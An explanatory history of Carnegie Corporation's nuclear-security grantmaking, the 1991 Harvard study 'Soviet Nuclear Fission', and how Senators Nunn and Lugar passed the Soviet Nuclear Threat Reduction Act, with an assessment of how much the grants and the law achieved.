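# Carnegie Corporation, the Harvard Study "Soviet Nuclear Fission" and the Nunn–Lugar Act

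## What had Carnegie Corporation paid for before the Soviet Union broke up?

The Nunn–Lugar Act, formally the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991, is the United States law under which the Pentagon began paying to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, took it through the Senate in November 1991, days after Ashton Carter of Harvard University had briefed them on the study *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 12, and it led to a lasting government program, Cooperative Threat Reduction. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grantmaking foundation that Andrew Carnegie set up in 1911, supported Carter's work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which he founded in 1910, is a separate organization and a think tank. Funders of policy research, lately including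 research on AI policy, have taken the case as a precedent for their own giving.

### The danger in 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials held President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest for three days and tried to take power. The coup failed, but it persuaded many observers abroad that the Soviet Union might soon collapse. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects extracts from the main histories and memoirs of what followed. One of them, a dissertation by Sara Kutchesfahani, puts the Soviet stockpile at 27,000 nuclear weapons.

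Strategic weapons are long-range weapons built to reach the other side's homeland: intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and the bombs and cruise missiles that heavy bombers carry. Tactical weapons are for the battlefield, and include artillery shells, mines and short-range rockets. They are generally smaller, which makes them more likely to be stolen. The Soviet strategic weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, four republics that were about to become separate countries. If Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had kept the weapons on their soil, they would have had the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world.

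Command and control is the set of arrangements that let a leadership fire its weapons and stop anyone else from firing them. It includes codes and locks, but also guards, officers and a chain of people who obey orders. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Carter*, a news story about a 2016 anniversary ceremony, Carter recalled that few people in 1991 had seen command and control as a human social system, one that could not stay healthy while the society around it disintegrated. Experts on accidental war tended to think about the weapons systems. The Soviet Union was also the first nuclear-armed state to break up, so there was no earlier case to follow.

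### The Avoiding Nuclear War program

Vartan Gregorian, a later president of Carnegie Corporation, said in its *Preventing Nuclear Catastrophe* (2016) that the foundation had made grants on atomic energy and nuclear weapons from the end of the Second World War through the 1960s, and then stopped. It returned to nuclear weapons in the 1980s. David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who had sat on its board, became president in 1982 and started the Avoiding Nuclear War program the next year.

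Hamburg already had some Soviet contacts. He had helped to organize a 1978 meeting on crisis prevention under the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists from rival countries together. Around 1980, in a joint arms control group, he befriended the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who later gave him a way to reach Gorbachev. Hamburg (1996), in *A Perspective on Carnegie Corporation's Program 1983-1997*, quoted his own 1983 essay, in which he had still promised only "a few grants" on the long-term chances of a better relationship with Moscow and warned that it would be very hard to do this without romantic illusions.

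The first large grants went to research centers and followed a sort of medical logic. Scholars were to map the paths to nuclear war, then look for ways to block each one, with special attention to war by accident. This work led to an emphasis on preventing crises rather than managing them. Hamburg thought the superpowers had been lucky in the Cuban missile crisis and should not count on managing another one. The practical advice was for each side to avoid nasty surprises, agree in advance on how to handle predictable flashpoints, make its vital interests clear, and keep up regular professional contact.

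Carnegie Corporation did not fund any of this work as a plan for the end of the Soviet Union. Its *Investments in Nuclear Security*, an undated backgrounder, puts the program's 1983 launch under the heading "Preparing for the Breakup of the Soviet Union", but that description was added in hindsight. According to Hamburg, the crisis prevention work assumed neither a great improvement in relations nor a great cut in stockpiles. He also recalled telling Gorbachev in 1988, three years before the Soviet Union broke up, that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century, and then asking Nunn, who was with him, whether he had got carried away. Nunn thought the direction was right and the timing perhaps a little optimistic.

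Who ran the program is less clear than most accounts suggest. Hamburg named Frederic Mosher as its chair. Later accounts often present Jane Wales, an arms control specialist who had served in President Jimmy Carter's administration, as Hamburg's partner from the beginning. Ashton Carter and William Perry credited both Hamburg and Wales with many years of support for exchanges between Soviet and American scholars. But the staff list in Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1989* (1989) has Mosher as chair and does not include Wales. She was a senior program officer at the foundation by early 1992. In 2016 the Pentagon honored her as a funder of Ashton Carter's work and the former chair of the foundation's Cooperative Security program, the successor to Avoiding Nuclear War.

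The same annual report lists new grants under the program that add up to about $8.6 million in the year to September 1989. The foundation had assets of about $909 million. Duke University received $606,000 over three years for a center on East–West trade and Soviet politics. The National Academy of Sciences received $600,000 over three years for its Committee on International Security and Arms Control, whose members met twice a year with a matching committee of Soviet scientists. Harvard received $227,000 for a joint American–Soviet study, under the political scientist Graham Allison, of confidence-building measures in Europe, such as advance notice of military maneuvers. The biggest university grants dated from the year before, when Harvard received $1.29 million for research and education on avoiding nuclear war and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $1.1 million for its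 defense and arms control program.

Some of the grants on this list already dealt with parts of the 1991 problem. The Duke center's first priority was the non-Russian republics, which had begun to question their ties to Moscow. The Nuclear Control Institute, a small Washington group, had $200,000 to work on plutonium security, including the risk of terrorist attacks on air shipments. But these grants went to separate people, and none of that year's new grants was for studying what would happen to the arsenal if the republics left. Still, in 1989 the foundation was supporting experts who could turn to that question quickly once it became urgent.

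The foundation also brought those experts together with legislators. In 1984 it began paying the Aspen Institute, which convenes policy meetings, to teach members of Congress about the Soviet Union. Dick Clark, a former senator, ran the series. Members of both parties and both houses spent several days at a time on retreat with leading specialists, working on a single problem. Hamburg found these retreats substantive and almost free of partisan rancor. By the time of the 1989 report, Clark had held five conferences and eight breakfast meetings, and another year cost $550,800. That sum and a grant to the American Association for the Advancement of Science for seminars and publications made up about a tenth of the program's new grants.

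According to Nunn and Lugar, Nunn was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest in August 1991, shortly after the coup, when another participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under central control. Carnegie and the MacArthur Foundation supported Aspen's congressional seminars, but the senators' account, as Soskis summarized it, leaves out who paid for the Budapest conference.

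### Cooperative security and the other foundations

In traditional arms control, two governments that distrust each other agree by treaty to limits and check that the other is keeping to them. In the late 1980s John Steinbruner, who headed foreign policy studies at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began with colleagues to develop a different approach called cooperative security. Its central idea is that rivals can make themselves safer by jointly securing and cutting their weapons, with each side open about how it guards what it has. The approach suited 1991 well, because a country that fears its rival will lose control of its bombs is also protected by the rival's locks and guards, so helping to pay for them is in its own interest.

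Most of the money at Brookings, one of the three main institutions in this story, came from sources other than Carnegie. Scott Kohler, in a 2007 case study that Soskis excerpted, counted seven grants from the MacArthur Foundation to Brookings between December 1984 and December 1989, the last of them worth $5 million over five years. In the year to September 1989, Carnegie's nuclear program made only one new grant to Brookings, $24,000 for writing on international relations by another scholar, Harold Saunders. Older Carnegie grants may still have been running, and Kohler credits Carnegie and Brookings's own endowment with supporting part of the work.

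The W. Alton Jones Foundation, a smaller funder, repeatedly partnered with Carnegie. In a 2000 essay, Wales listed it with Carnegie and MacArthur as a supporter of Steinbruner's early work. The three foundations also funded the Natural Resources Defense Council's experiments in verifying arms agreements and a group of American and Soviet scientists who developed disarmament options for Gorbachev. Carnegie and Jones together paid for a series of Washington dinners where their grantees discussed long-term security options with officials and people from Congress.

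The idea then spread from Brookings to two universities. With money from Carnegie and MacArthur, Brookings formed a consortium with Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control and the Carnegie Endowment. Wales also counted a Moscow institute for the study of the United States and Canada as a member. Perry's group at Stanford studied the Soviet military industries and whether they could drive an economic recovery once they stopped making weapons, while Carter's group at Harvard studied the nuclear arsenal. Steinbruner, Perry and Carter set out the joint position in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*, which appeared in 1992, after the law had passed. The phrase "cooperative security" was already in use by 1989, when Carnegie Corporation listed a Cornell University report called *Towards a Cooperative Security Regime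 in Europe* among the results of its grants.

### The Prevention of Proliferation group

In the early 1990s Carnegie also began to assemble its own panels. The first was the Committee on Reducing the Nuclear Danger, chaired by McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser; Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the physicist Sidney Drell. The second was the Prevention of Proliferation group, which some sources call a task force and others a committee. It brought specialists in cooperative security and conflict resolution together with experts on the treaties, inspections and enforcement meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

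According to Hamburg, its steering committee had five members: himself, Perry, Steinbruner, Nunn and Lugar. The two senators who would sponsor the law thus served alongside the foundation's president and two of its leading grantees. Carter and Perry wrote that they had often met both senators at Carnegie meetings over the years. When Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar in November 1991, they already knew him and had followed this line of work for some time.

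The dates are hard to reconcile. Hamburg dated the major grant for the group, which Wales organized, to early 1992, some weeks after Bush had signed the act. He also wrote that Carter reported the study's findings to the group in 1992, but Carter and Perry dated the briefing to November 19, 1991. The five may already have been meeting before the formal grant, or Hamburg, writing five years later, may have confused the original law with the 1992 amendment that widened it. If his date for the grant is right, that grant cannot have paid for the study.

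### Who paid for the study?

The accounts also disagree on how the money reached Harvard. The two outside histories that bear on this are Kohler's case study and one that Paul Bernstein and Jason Wood wrote for the National Defense University in 2010.

| Account | Who paid | By what route |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation | Carnegie | Grants to Brookings for the Prevention of Proliferation task force, which produced the study |
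| Bernstein and Wood | Carnegie | Funding for the Harvard study, with no go-between mentioned |
| Hamburg | Carnegie | Support for Carter's center at Harvard, with the group as an audience for the findings |
| Soskis | Carnegie and MacArthur | Grants to the task force, which produced the study |
| Kohler | MacArthur and Carnegie | MacArthur's $5 million to Brookings for much of the research, and support from both for the consortium |

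These versions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the same few people worked in the center, the consortium and the task force, and money for one helped the others. They disagree mainly over whether the task force commissioned the study or only heard about it. Hamburg's version seems more likely. Carter said that he and his Harvard colleagues wrote the study and did not yet have an audience in power when they finished it. A former member of the Harvard staff told Kutchesfahani that Nunn's interest had sped the project up and sharpened it, which also suggests that the project began at the university and gained his support later.

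None of these accounts gives the cost of the study. The foundation had paid out the last $665,000 of its 1988 grant of $1.29 million to Harvard by September 1989, two years too early to have funded the study. Harvard's Belfer Center, as Carter's old center is now called, has said only that Carnegie "poured millions" into grants that helped to keep the Soviet weapons safe. The study's exact cost, and the date of the Prevention of Proliferation grant, may be in the foundation's grant files, which Columbia University's library holds and describes in *Carnegie Corporation of New York, Series III* (2025).

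## What did the Harvard study say, and how did it become part of a law?

Kurt Campbell, Ashton Carter, Steven Miller and Charles Zraket wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission* at Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, which published it in November 1991. Graham Allison was not an author, though some accounts name him as one. The confusion probably comes from the sequel, *Cooperative Denuclearization*, which Harvard published in 1993 with Allison as the first-named editor and Carter and Miller among the other editors. Allison had raised a similar alarm on his own in 1991. According to Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey (2017), in *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation*, he was in Moscow during the August coup, and on September 6 he sent a private memorandum to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wanted the United States to help bring every Soviet warhead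 back to Russian territory at once.

### The argument and its critics

Carnegie Corporation's later summary, which Soskis excerpted, describes the Soviet system of nuclear control as weak to begin with and liable to break down under revolution, secession or civil chaos. Carter and his co-authors saw three dangers in this. The new republics might each end up with part of the arsenal. Someone might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon without authority. And weapons, parts or knowledge might leave Soviet territory and help other countries build bombs.

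Nuclear material and expertise could leak abroad even if no one captured a complete weapon. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the hardest parts of a bomb to make, so a buyer with a few kilograms of either has skipped most of the work. An unpaid weapons designer can take a job in another country.

The size of the stockpile made all this worse. Carter and his colleagues put it at 27,000 weapons, so losing just one hundredth of one percent would mean about three missing bombs. American estimates differed by as much as 6,000 weapons, so outsiders could not have noticed that three were gone. Senators who spoke about the problem that November used figures of 27,000 and 30,000, while the Soviet specialist Kramer (1991) gave 33,000 in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*.

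The study mainly recommended a program of American help to whatever governments replaced the Soviet Union. On September 27 Bush had announced deep cuts in American tactical weapons and suggested that the two countries work together on storing, moving and dismantling warheads, and on October 5 Gorbachev had answered with cuts of his own. Moscow was already willing to disarm but lacked money and equipment. Carter and his co-authors therefore urged both governments to carry out their pledges quickly, with American technical help to transport, store, disable and dismantle the weapons.

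Other analysts were much less worried. Kramer pointed out that nobody could fire a Soviet weapon without two sets of codes, held by different authorities, and the cooperation of many officers. Since the spring of 1990 Soviet troops had been moving warheads out of the Baltic republics and the Caucasus, where unrest was worst. He put the chance of a separatist group capturing a weapon at "virtually zero", and thought Soviet officials who stressed the danger mostly wanted Western money.

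In *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1991) also called the risk of an unauthorized launch slight. He argued that the republics would have to overpower Soviet soldiers to reach the missiles, and then could not operate them. He accused Western leaders of using nuclear fears to prop up the central government in Moscow, which he thought the United States should be glad to see go. He wanted Russia to take over the whole strategic arsenal, and Congress to spend about $6 billion a year on missile defenses.

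These are good arguments against the fear that rebels would storm a base and launch a missile, but they are much weaker against the risk of theft by insiders. The safeguards Kramer described depended on guards and officers staying loyal, and by November senators were hearing that Soviet soldiers were short of food and living in tents. The Soviet Defense Ministry had complained that people were stealing equipment from army units. Spring had also left tactical weapons out of his argument because they could not reach the United States, although they were the most exposed to theft.

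Kramer's suspicion about money is harder to dismiss, because the loudest Soviet warnings came from the atomic energy ministry, which stood to receive the aid. In late November, Sergei Zelentsov, an engineer who helped run weapons security for the Soviet Defense Ministry, told American negotiators that he did not share their sense of urgency and doubted that his country needed their help. But Zelentsov had his own reason to play down the danger, since acknowledging it would have meant admitting that his organization might fail.

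The two camps were fairly close on practical measures. Spring, too, wanted Washington to offer advice on guarding bases, technology to prevent unauthorized use, and help in destroying weapons.

### The Nunn–Aspin amendment

Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, was the first member of Congress to act. About a week after the coup, the committee heard his proposal for $1 billion in humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union. Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, returned from Moscow in early September and persuaded Aspin to include help with dismantling nuclear weapons. On September 12, Aspin published a white paper on the nuclear risks of Soviet instability. Members of Congress were therefore already proposing to pay for Soviet nuclear security two months before Harvard published its study.

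That autumn, while House and Senate negotiators were reconciling their versions of the annual defense authorization bill, Nunn and Aspin added a joint plan to the bill. Besides the destruction of nuclear and chemical weapons, the plan covered humanitarian aid, the conversion of arms factories to civilian work, the cleanup of military sites, and training and housing for officers leaving the Soviet missile forces.

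All of this was easy to attack as foreign aid at a time when many Americans were worried about their own jobs. On November 5 Harris Wofford, a Democrat, won a special Senate election in Pennsylvania after campaigning on problems at home, especially health insurance. Politicians in both parties took the result as a warning. James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, later complained that some of his colleagues had become so isolationist since the Pennsylvania vote that they might as well go back to believing in a flat earth. The White House did not help. Nunn defended the plan in a Senate speech on November 13, but he had to withdraw it.

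### The Soviet visitors

While the amendment was failing, Soviet officials and scholars were in Washington asking for much the same thing. Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic power and industry, led a delegation there from October 18 to 24. He told officials and members of Congress that his country had to destroy about 15,000 warheads over the next seven to nine years, and that new storage buildings alone would cost $2 billion. He asked Congress for $400 million, the same sum the final law allowed, although nothing in the record of the Senate debate connects the two.

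Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, heard the delegation as a member of the Senate's arms control observer group and became convinced that Congress should act before its winter recess. On November 15 Nunn and Lugar met Sergei Rogov and Andrei Kokoshin, who warned that the republics might fight over the weapons.

Carnegie Corporation also had some connection to these visits. One of Mikhailov's two hosts, the Natural Resources Defense Council, was a Carnegie grantee. Rogov and Kokoshin came from the Moscow institute that Jane Wales counted as a member of the Carnegie-backed consortium. The Soviet warnings and the Harvard study reached the senators partly through the same circle of people, though neither connection shows that Carnegie paid for the trips.

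### From the briefing to the vote

On November 19, six days after Nunn withdrew the amendment, Hamburg brought Carter, William Perry and John Steinbruner to see Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented the study's findings. The senators and their aides, Robert Bell, Kenneth Myers and Richard Combs, were already working on a similar plan. After the others left, Carter and the three aides drafted a bill.

Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators from both parties to a working breakfast, where Carter gave the briefing again. The group agreed to propose $500 million for destroying weapons and a separate $200 million for humanitarian aid. Carter and Perry later wrote that some of the support came from horse trading rather than concern about the danger, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about it. The day after the breakfast, Nunn and Lugar made their case in a *Washington Post* column.

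Congress was about to go home, so they needed a bill that was already moving. They chose H.R. 3807, which let the president give surplus tanks and artillery to NATO allies under a new treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The House had taken it up on the day of Carter's first briefing. The Senate debated the Nunn–Lugar amendment on Monday, November 25. The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) shows how much of the study had gone into the amendment.

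Soskis left that question open in 2013. Nunn cited the Harvard study in his speech and listed the three dangers it identified. The amendment lists the same three in the same order and in nearly the same words, including the phrase "ultimate disposition of nuclear weapons among emerging political structures". So the bill's explanation of why Congress should act was more or less the study's summary. The remedies had more than one source. Carter and his colleagues had recommended help with transport, storage and dismantling, but Bush had offered cooperation on the same tasks in September, and the amendment cites that offer. The spending limit and the reporting rules came from the senators' negotiations.

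Nunn and Lugar had learned from the defeat of the earlier plan. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, told the Senate that they had taken out the humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and arms workers. Several speakers insisted that the rest was not foreign aid. Nunn called it self-defense, and also "SDI up close", after the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program then costing the country $4 billion. He argued that destroying a warhead on the ground was cheaper than shooting it down in flight.

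Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, made the most serious objection. He argued that if Americans paid to destroy old Soviet weapons, Moscow could spend what it saved on new ones, and that intelligence reports showed it was still modernizing its strategic forces. Lugar conceded that the Soviets might eventually pay for the work themselves, but thought it worth the money to have it done sooner. Joseph Biden of Delaware said an aide to Gorbachev had estimated that the work would take 40 years with existing Soviet facilities. If that was roughly right, American money would mostly pay for destruction that would not otherwise happen soon, so Moscow would save little that it could spend on new weapons.

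The president's position was still unclear on the day of the vote. Nunn had sent copies of the amendment to the White House and the departments, and had met neither opposition nor support. Robert Dole, the Republican leader, asked Democrats not to attack Bush for helping foreigners if he spent the money. The amendment then passed 86 to 8. All eight opponents were Republicans, and Wofford voted in favor.

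The Congressional Record shows that the Senate voted on the amendment on November 25, twelve days after Nunn had given up on the earlier plan. Later accounts often get the date wrong. Carter and Perry give it as November 28, Thanksgiving Day, and say the amendment was attached to the annual defense bill. Budjeryn and colleagues give it as November 27, the day Congress agreed on the final text.

### What the law did

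The final text, the U.S. Congress's *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991), authorized the president to set up a program but did not oblige him to. The program could have three purposes:

- destroying nuclear, chemical and other weapons;
- transporting, storing, disabling and safeguarding weapons in connection with their destruction;
- establishing safeguards against proliferation that the United States could verify.

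The Senate set a limit of $500 million for this work. The final act lowered the limit to $400 million and allowed up to another $100 million for humanitarian aid under a separate title.

In Congress, one law normally authorizes a program and another supplies the funds. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, supported Nunn and Lugar but insisted that they keep the two steps separate. He worried that the authority would then go unused for months, so he added a request that negotiators on an emergency spending bill take up the funding immediately. In that bill, Congress allowed the secretary of defense to transfer up to $400 million, about 0.14 percent of the year's $291 billion defense budget, from the Pentagon's operation and maintenance budget or its working capital accounts. The secretary could not take money from training or anything else he considered essential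 to readiness. Supporters could truthfully say that they had not raised spending or cut domestic programs, but the Pentagon had to find the money in its own operating budget.

The senators had also argued over the conditions for aid. Before a government could receive help, the president had to certify that it was committed to six things: putting substantial resources of its own into the work, limiting military modernization and not replacing the weapons it destroyed, keeping material from old warheads out of new ones, letting Americans verify the destruction, complying with arms control agreements, and respecting human rights.

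Nunn credited the verification condition to Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee. Helms cosponsored the amendment but missed the vote. Biden would have preferred no conditions. He compared them to refusing to help a man unload a gun he was pointing at you because the man had broken some other promise.

As a compromise, the law required the president to certify that recipients were "committed to" complying with arms control treaties, rather than that they actually complied. Wallop reminded the Senate that the government's own report that February had found the Soviet Union in violation of treaties on missile defense and biological weapons. If the law had required actual compliance, the president could hardly have certified anyone. The words "committed to" let him use his judgment, and Wallop complained, accurately, that they bound nobody.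 In December a Pentagon lawyer, Jack Beard, worked out a way for the administration to meet the requirement, and officials used it every year until Congress lifted the conditions under President George W. Bush.

Congress added one clause not in the Senate's amendment, which directed the president to seek repayment where he thought it appropriate and to encourage governments to pay in oil, minerals or industrial goods. Congress also required 15 days' notice before the administration committed any money, and a report every quarter.

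Bush signed the act on December 12. His signing statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991) opened with the transfer of military equipment within NATO, the bill's original subject. On December 8, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The drafters had allowed for this by extending the aid to the republics and "any successor entities".

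### The senators' trip and the move into government

In March 1992 Nunn and Lugar went to Russia and Ukraine to see the problem for themselves, with two other members of the Armed Services Committee, John Warner and Jeff Bingaman. Carter, Perry, Hamburg and the three aides who had drafted the bill went with them. Carnegie Corporation subsidized the trip. Afterwards Nunn and Lugar briefed other senators and won Bush's support for more money.

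In the law for fiscal 1993, they also added authority to convert arms factories, clean up the environment and house former missile officers. These were among the measures they had dropped in November 1991 to get any bill passed. The foundation's role in this stage is easier to trace than its role in the study, because both senators credited it with paying for the trip.

Three of the people who had pressed for the Nunn–Lugar program from outside the executive branch came to run it after President Bill Clinton took office in January 1993. Clinton made Aspin his secretary of defense, with Perry as deputy, and Perry succeeded Aspin in 1994. Carter became an assistant secretary of defense with direct responsibility for the program. *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Bernstein and Wood, 2010) opens with Carter's memories of four visits between 1994 and 1996 to a missile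 base at Pervomaysk in Ukraine.

The financing also changed. For fiscal 1992 and 1993, the Pentagon had to take the money from its existing accounts. For fiscal 1994, the administration requested $400 million for cooperative threat reduction in its own budget, according to the U.S. Congress's *Conference Report on the FY94 National Defense Authorization Act* (1993), and both chambers provided the full amount.

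## How much difference did the grants make, and how much did the law?

Carnegie Corporation can take credit for safer weapons only if its grants helped bring about the Nunn–Lugar Act and the act achieved something that would not have happened anyway. The evidence about the grants comes mostly from the memories of people who took part. Official numbers on the act are plentiful but harder to interpret than they appear.

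Some accounts give the foundations nearly all the credit. The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in San Francisco, traced the whole approach to a team of Harvard and Stanford scholars in 1990 and 1991, funded mainly by Carnegie. In a conversation summarized by Open Philanthropy (2014), Carl Robichaud, who worked on nuclear security at Carnegie, similarly said the program had begun outside government, largely with research and pilot projects funded by the MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford foundations.

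### Soskis's "control"

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, examined these claims in July 2013 for the researchers whose work became Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He surveyed foundation reports, histories and memoirs, but the Harvard study itself was still on his reading list. Even so, he thought the sources he had surveyed came closer to settling the question of impact than those for the other cases he had studied.

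He credited the foundations with paying for the research, bringing the researchers and senators together, and supporting for more than a decade the field in which all these people worked. He found that the slow building of the field was the least well documented of the three. He also left open whether Carter's team could have done the work on Harvard's own money.

In his most interesting argument, he treats the Nunn–Aspin amendment as a "control", a comparison case without the factor being tested. Nunn tried to pass it in early November and failed. Senators then heard Carter present the study, and within two weeks a bill with many of the same provisions passed by 86 to 8. If the briefing was the main thing that changed in between, it probably explains why the second bill passed.

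But a lot else changed in those two weeks. The bill was narrower, with a lower spending limit, strict conditions and no retraining of Soviet officers, and it had a Republican sponsor. Soviet visitors had been asking for help and had convinced at least one senator, Ted Stevens. David Boren of Oklahoma, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, cited "significant warnings from the intelligence community", according to the Congressional Record. Party leaders had also agreed to stop attacking each other over the issue.

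Another problem with the comparison is that senators never voted on Nunn–Aspin, although Soskis wrote that several who had voted against it changed their votes. Nunn took the plan out of the defense bill before the final vote, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*. Nunn and Lugar said only that they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly. They may well be right, but without an earlier vote, nobody can count how many senators changed their minds.

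Some of the 86 had certainly supported the idea already. Carl Levin of Michigan had been so unhappy about losing the earlier plan that he had decided to vote against the whole defense bill. James Exon had defended the plan on the floor on November 7. During the debate Nunn thanked John Warner, Paul Sarbanes and Paul Simon for backing him when the idea was under attack.

A second vote that evening is a better test than the one Soskis used. Boren and William Cohen of Maine proposed spending up to $200 million to fly food and medicine to Soviet cities. The Senate approved this by 87 to 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*, although humanitarian aid had been the most unpopular part of Nunn–Aspin. Boren argued mainly that hunger might bring down Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin and leave the arsenal to a hostile government. He relied on intelligence briefings,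 two American ambassadors and Soviet visitors. Cohen thought the airlift was more urgent than dismantling weapons.

The senators at Carter's breakfast had discussed both sums, so the briefing may have helped the airlift a little. But a study of who controlled the warheads is unlikely to be why 87 senators voted to send food. The mood of the whole Senate had shifted, and the study was at most one of several causes.

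### Did the briefing win over Lugar?

If the briefing recruited Lugar, his sponsorship would count in Carnegie's favor rather than as a rival explanation for the bill's success. In an account that Soskis excerpted, Richard Combs, the Nunn aide who helped draft the bill, recalled that the briefing impressed Lugar, who then agreed to help Nunn revive the plan. Lugar said that he had already been following the issue and had approached Nunn to offer help before the session ended.

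In a 1999 article, Lugar credited warnings from Russian leaders with starting the legislation, and the dates support this account. He and Nunn had met Rogov and Kokoshin together on November 15, four days before the briefing, and Carter and Perry found that the senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme. The briefing may have strengthened Lugar's commitment, but it probably did not create it.

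Nunn needed even less persuading. Soskis read a 1997 essay by Nunn as showing that foundation-funded research had not given Nunn the idea. Combs wrote that the study "reinforced" a conviction Nunn already had, and Bernstein and Wood used the same word. Nunn told the Senate that he had kept trying despite the opposition because he doubted the same things would still be possible in February or March.

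### The case for the experts

Sara Kutchesfahani made the fullest case for the scholars' influence in her 2010 dissertation. She treated them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and bring it to people in power. In her account, American and Soviet experts first framed the danger as a matter of national security and then worked out the details at their regular meetings. The senators took the result to Congress, and some of the experts later helped carry it out. One of her interviewees called Hamburg the "principal instigator" of the meeting with Nunn and Lugar.

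Not all of Kutchesfahani's interviewees credited the foundations. Two told her that the idea had come from academics or other thinkers outside government, while an American arms control expert said that none of it would have happened without the Russians. She also credited the Soviet visitors with shifting the senators' focus from humanitarian aid to national security. Soskis was not convinced, because much of the American research already contained the security argument.

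A former member of the Harvard staff gave the most balanced account. He said Congress might not have had the content for a law without the study's early findings, and the scholars could never have turned their ideas into policy without the senators. He added that the two groups might never have connected if the main people had not already known one another. This is probably the best argument for Carnegie's grants, because it means they deserve credit for the meetings as well as the study.

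Scott Kohler, more cautious than most, wrote that tracing the act directly to the grants would be "a gross oversimplification" and would probably exaggerate the foundations' role. He still thought it undeniable that the foundations had promoted this kind of cooperation since the mid-1980s and had helped arrange the crucial meeting.

In his doctoral thesis at Monash University, *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, Newman (2001) called Congress "decisive" in designing and carrying out the program. He interviewed Carter and Steven Miller, who both helped write the Harvard study, and Lugar's aide Kenneth Myers. But he was explaining American policy in terms of Congress and international relations theory, not dividing the credit between senators and foundations, and Congress could still have relied on outside experts while playing the decisive role he described.

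### What would have happened without the study?

Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, "but almost undoubtedly not as fast". He thought even a short delay could have mattered because the Soviet Union was so unstable.

Congress would probably have come back to the problem. When Nunn withdrew the earlier plan, he said he would press it in separate legislation early the next year, though he feared election-year politics would defeat it. He also thought the administration probably already had enough authority for some limited cooperation on weapons.

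In another bill, Alan Cranston of California and Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had proposed trading American food for uranium from Soviet warheads, diluted until it was useless for bombs. Cranston offered this as an amendment on November 25 but withdrew it when Biden promised that the committee would take it up urgently in the next session.

Nunn's fear about 1992 also proved too pessimistic. On October 24, 1992, ten days before the presidential election, Bush signed the FREEDOM Support Act, a much broader package of aid to the former Soviet republics. Nunn–Lugar may have made that vote easier by showing that senators could support such aid and survive politically. Still, the law would much more likely have been delayed by several months, perhaps a year, than never passed. Or Nunn and Lugar might have passed their bill that same week without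 Carter, since their aides were already working on it.

### What did the extra months buy?

Soskis's argument about speed depends on American help arriving early enough to matter, but it came too late for the tactical weapons. The Pentagon could do little inside Russia until the two governments signed a legal framework for the work on June 17, 1992. The last tactical weapons had left Ukraine for Russia in early May, and those in the other republics were already gone. The Russian military moved them with its own trains and crews. Newman, too, noted that these weapons went back quickly and were outside the program's scope.

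The weapons most exposed to theft were back in Russia about six weeks before the money could be paid out. If Congress had waited until March or April to pass the law, the June agreement could probably still have gone ahead on the same date.

The early law might have helped indirectly. American officials who visited the republics in early 1992 had money to offer, and the prospect of aid may have made the new governments more cooperative. This is plausible but hard to show, and it would be a smaller benefit than keeping thousands of loose battlefield weapons off the black market.

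After that, whether the program existed mattered more than when it started. Warheads in Russia still needed secure storage, and the long-range missiles in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were still in their silos or on their launchers.

### What did the program achieve?

Lugar reported that by December 2009 the program had dealt with 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 498 missile sites, 155 bombers, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 metric tons of chemical weapons. By 2013 the official count of warheads had risen to 7,616.

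Soskis, following Bernstein and Wood, described the warheads as "dismantled or eliminated", but the official term is "deactivated". Crews deactivate a warhead by removing it from its missile or from the deployed force. Russia might then dismantle it or store it. Russia dismantled warheads in plants where Americans were not allowed to watch. The tally is much more reliable for missiles, silos and submarines, because American contractors paid for the cutting and inspectors could see the pieces.

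Better evidence that Russia dismantled warheads in large numbers comes from a deal similar to what Cranston had proposed. The deal was separate from Cooperative Threat Reduction, so the program can't be credited with the result. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy fuel made from 500 metric tons of Russian weapons uranium, which the two governments estimated was equivalent to about 20,000 warheads. Deliveries ended in 2013.

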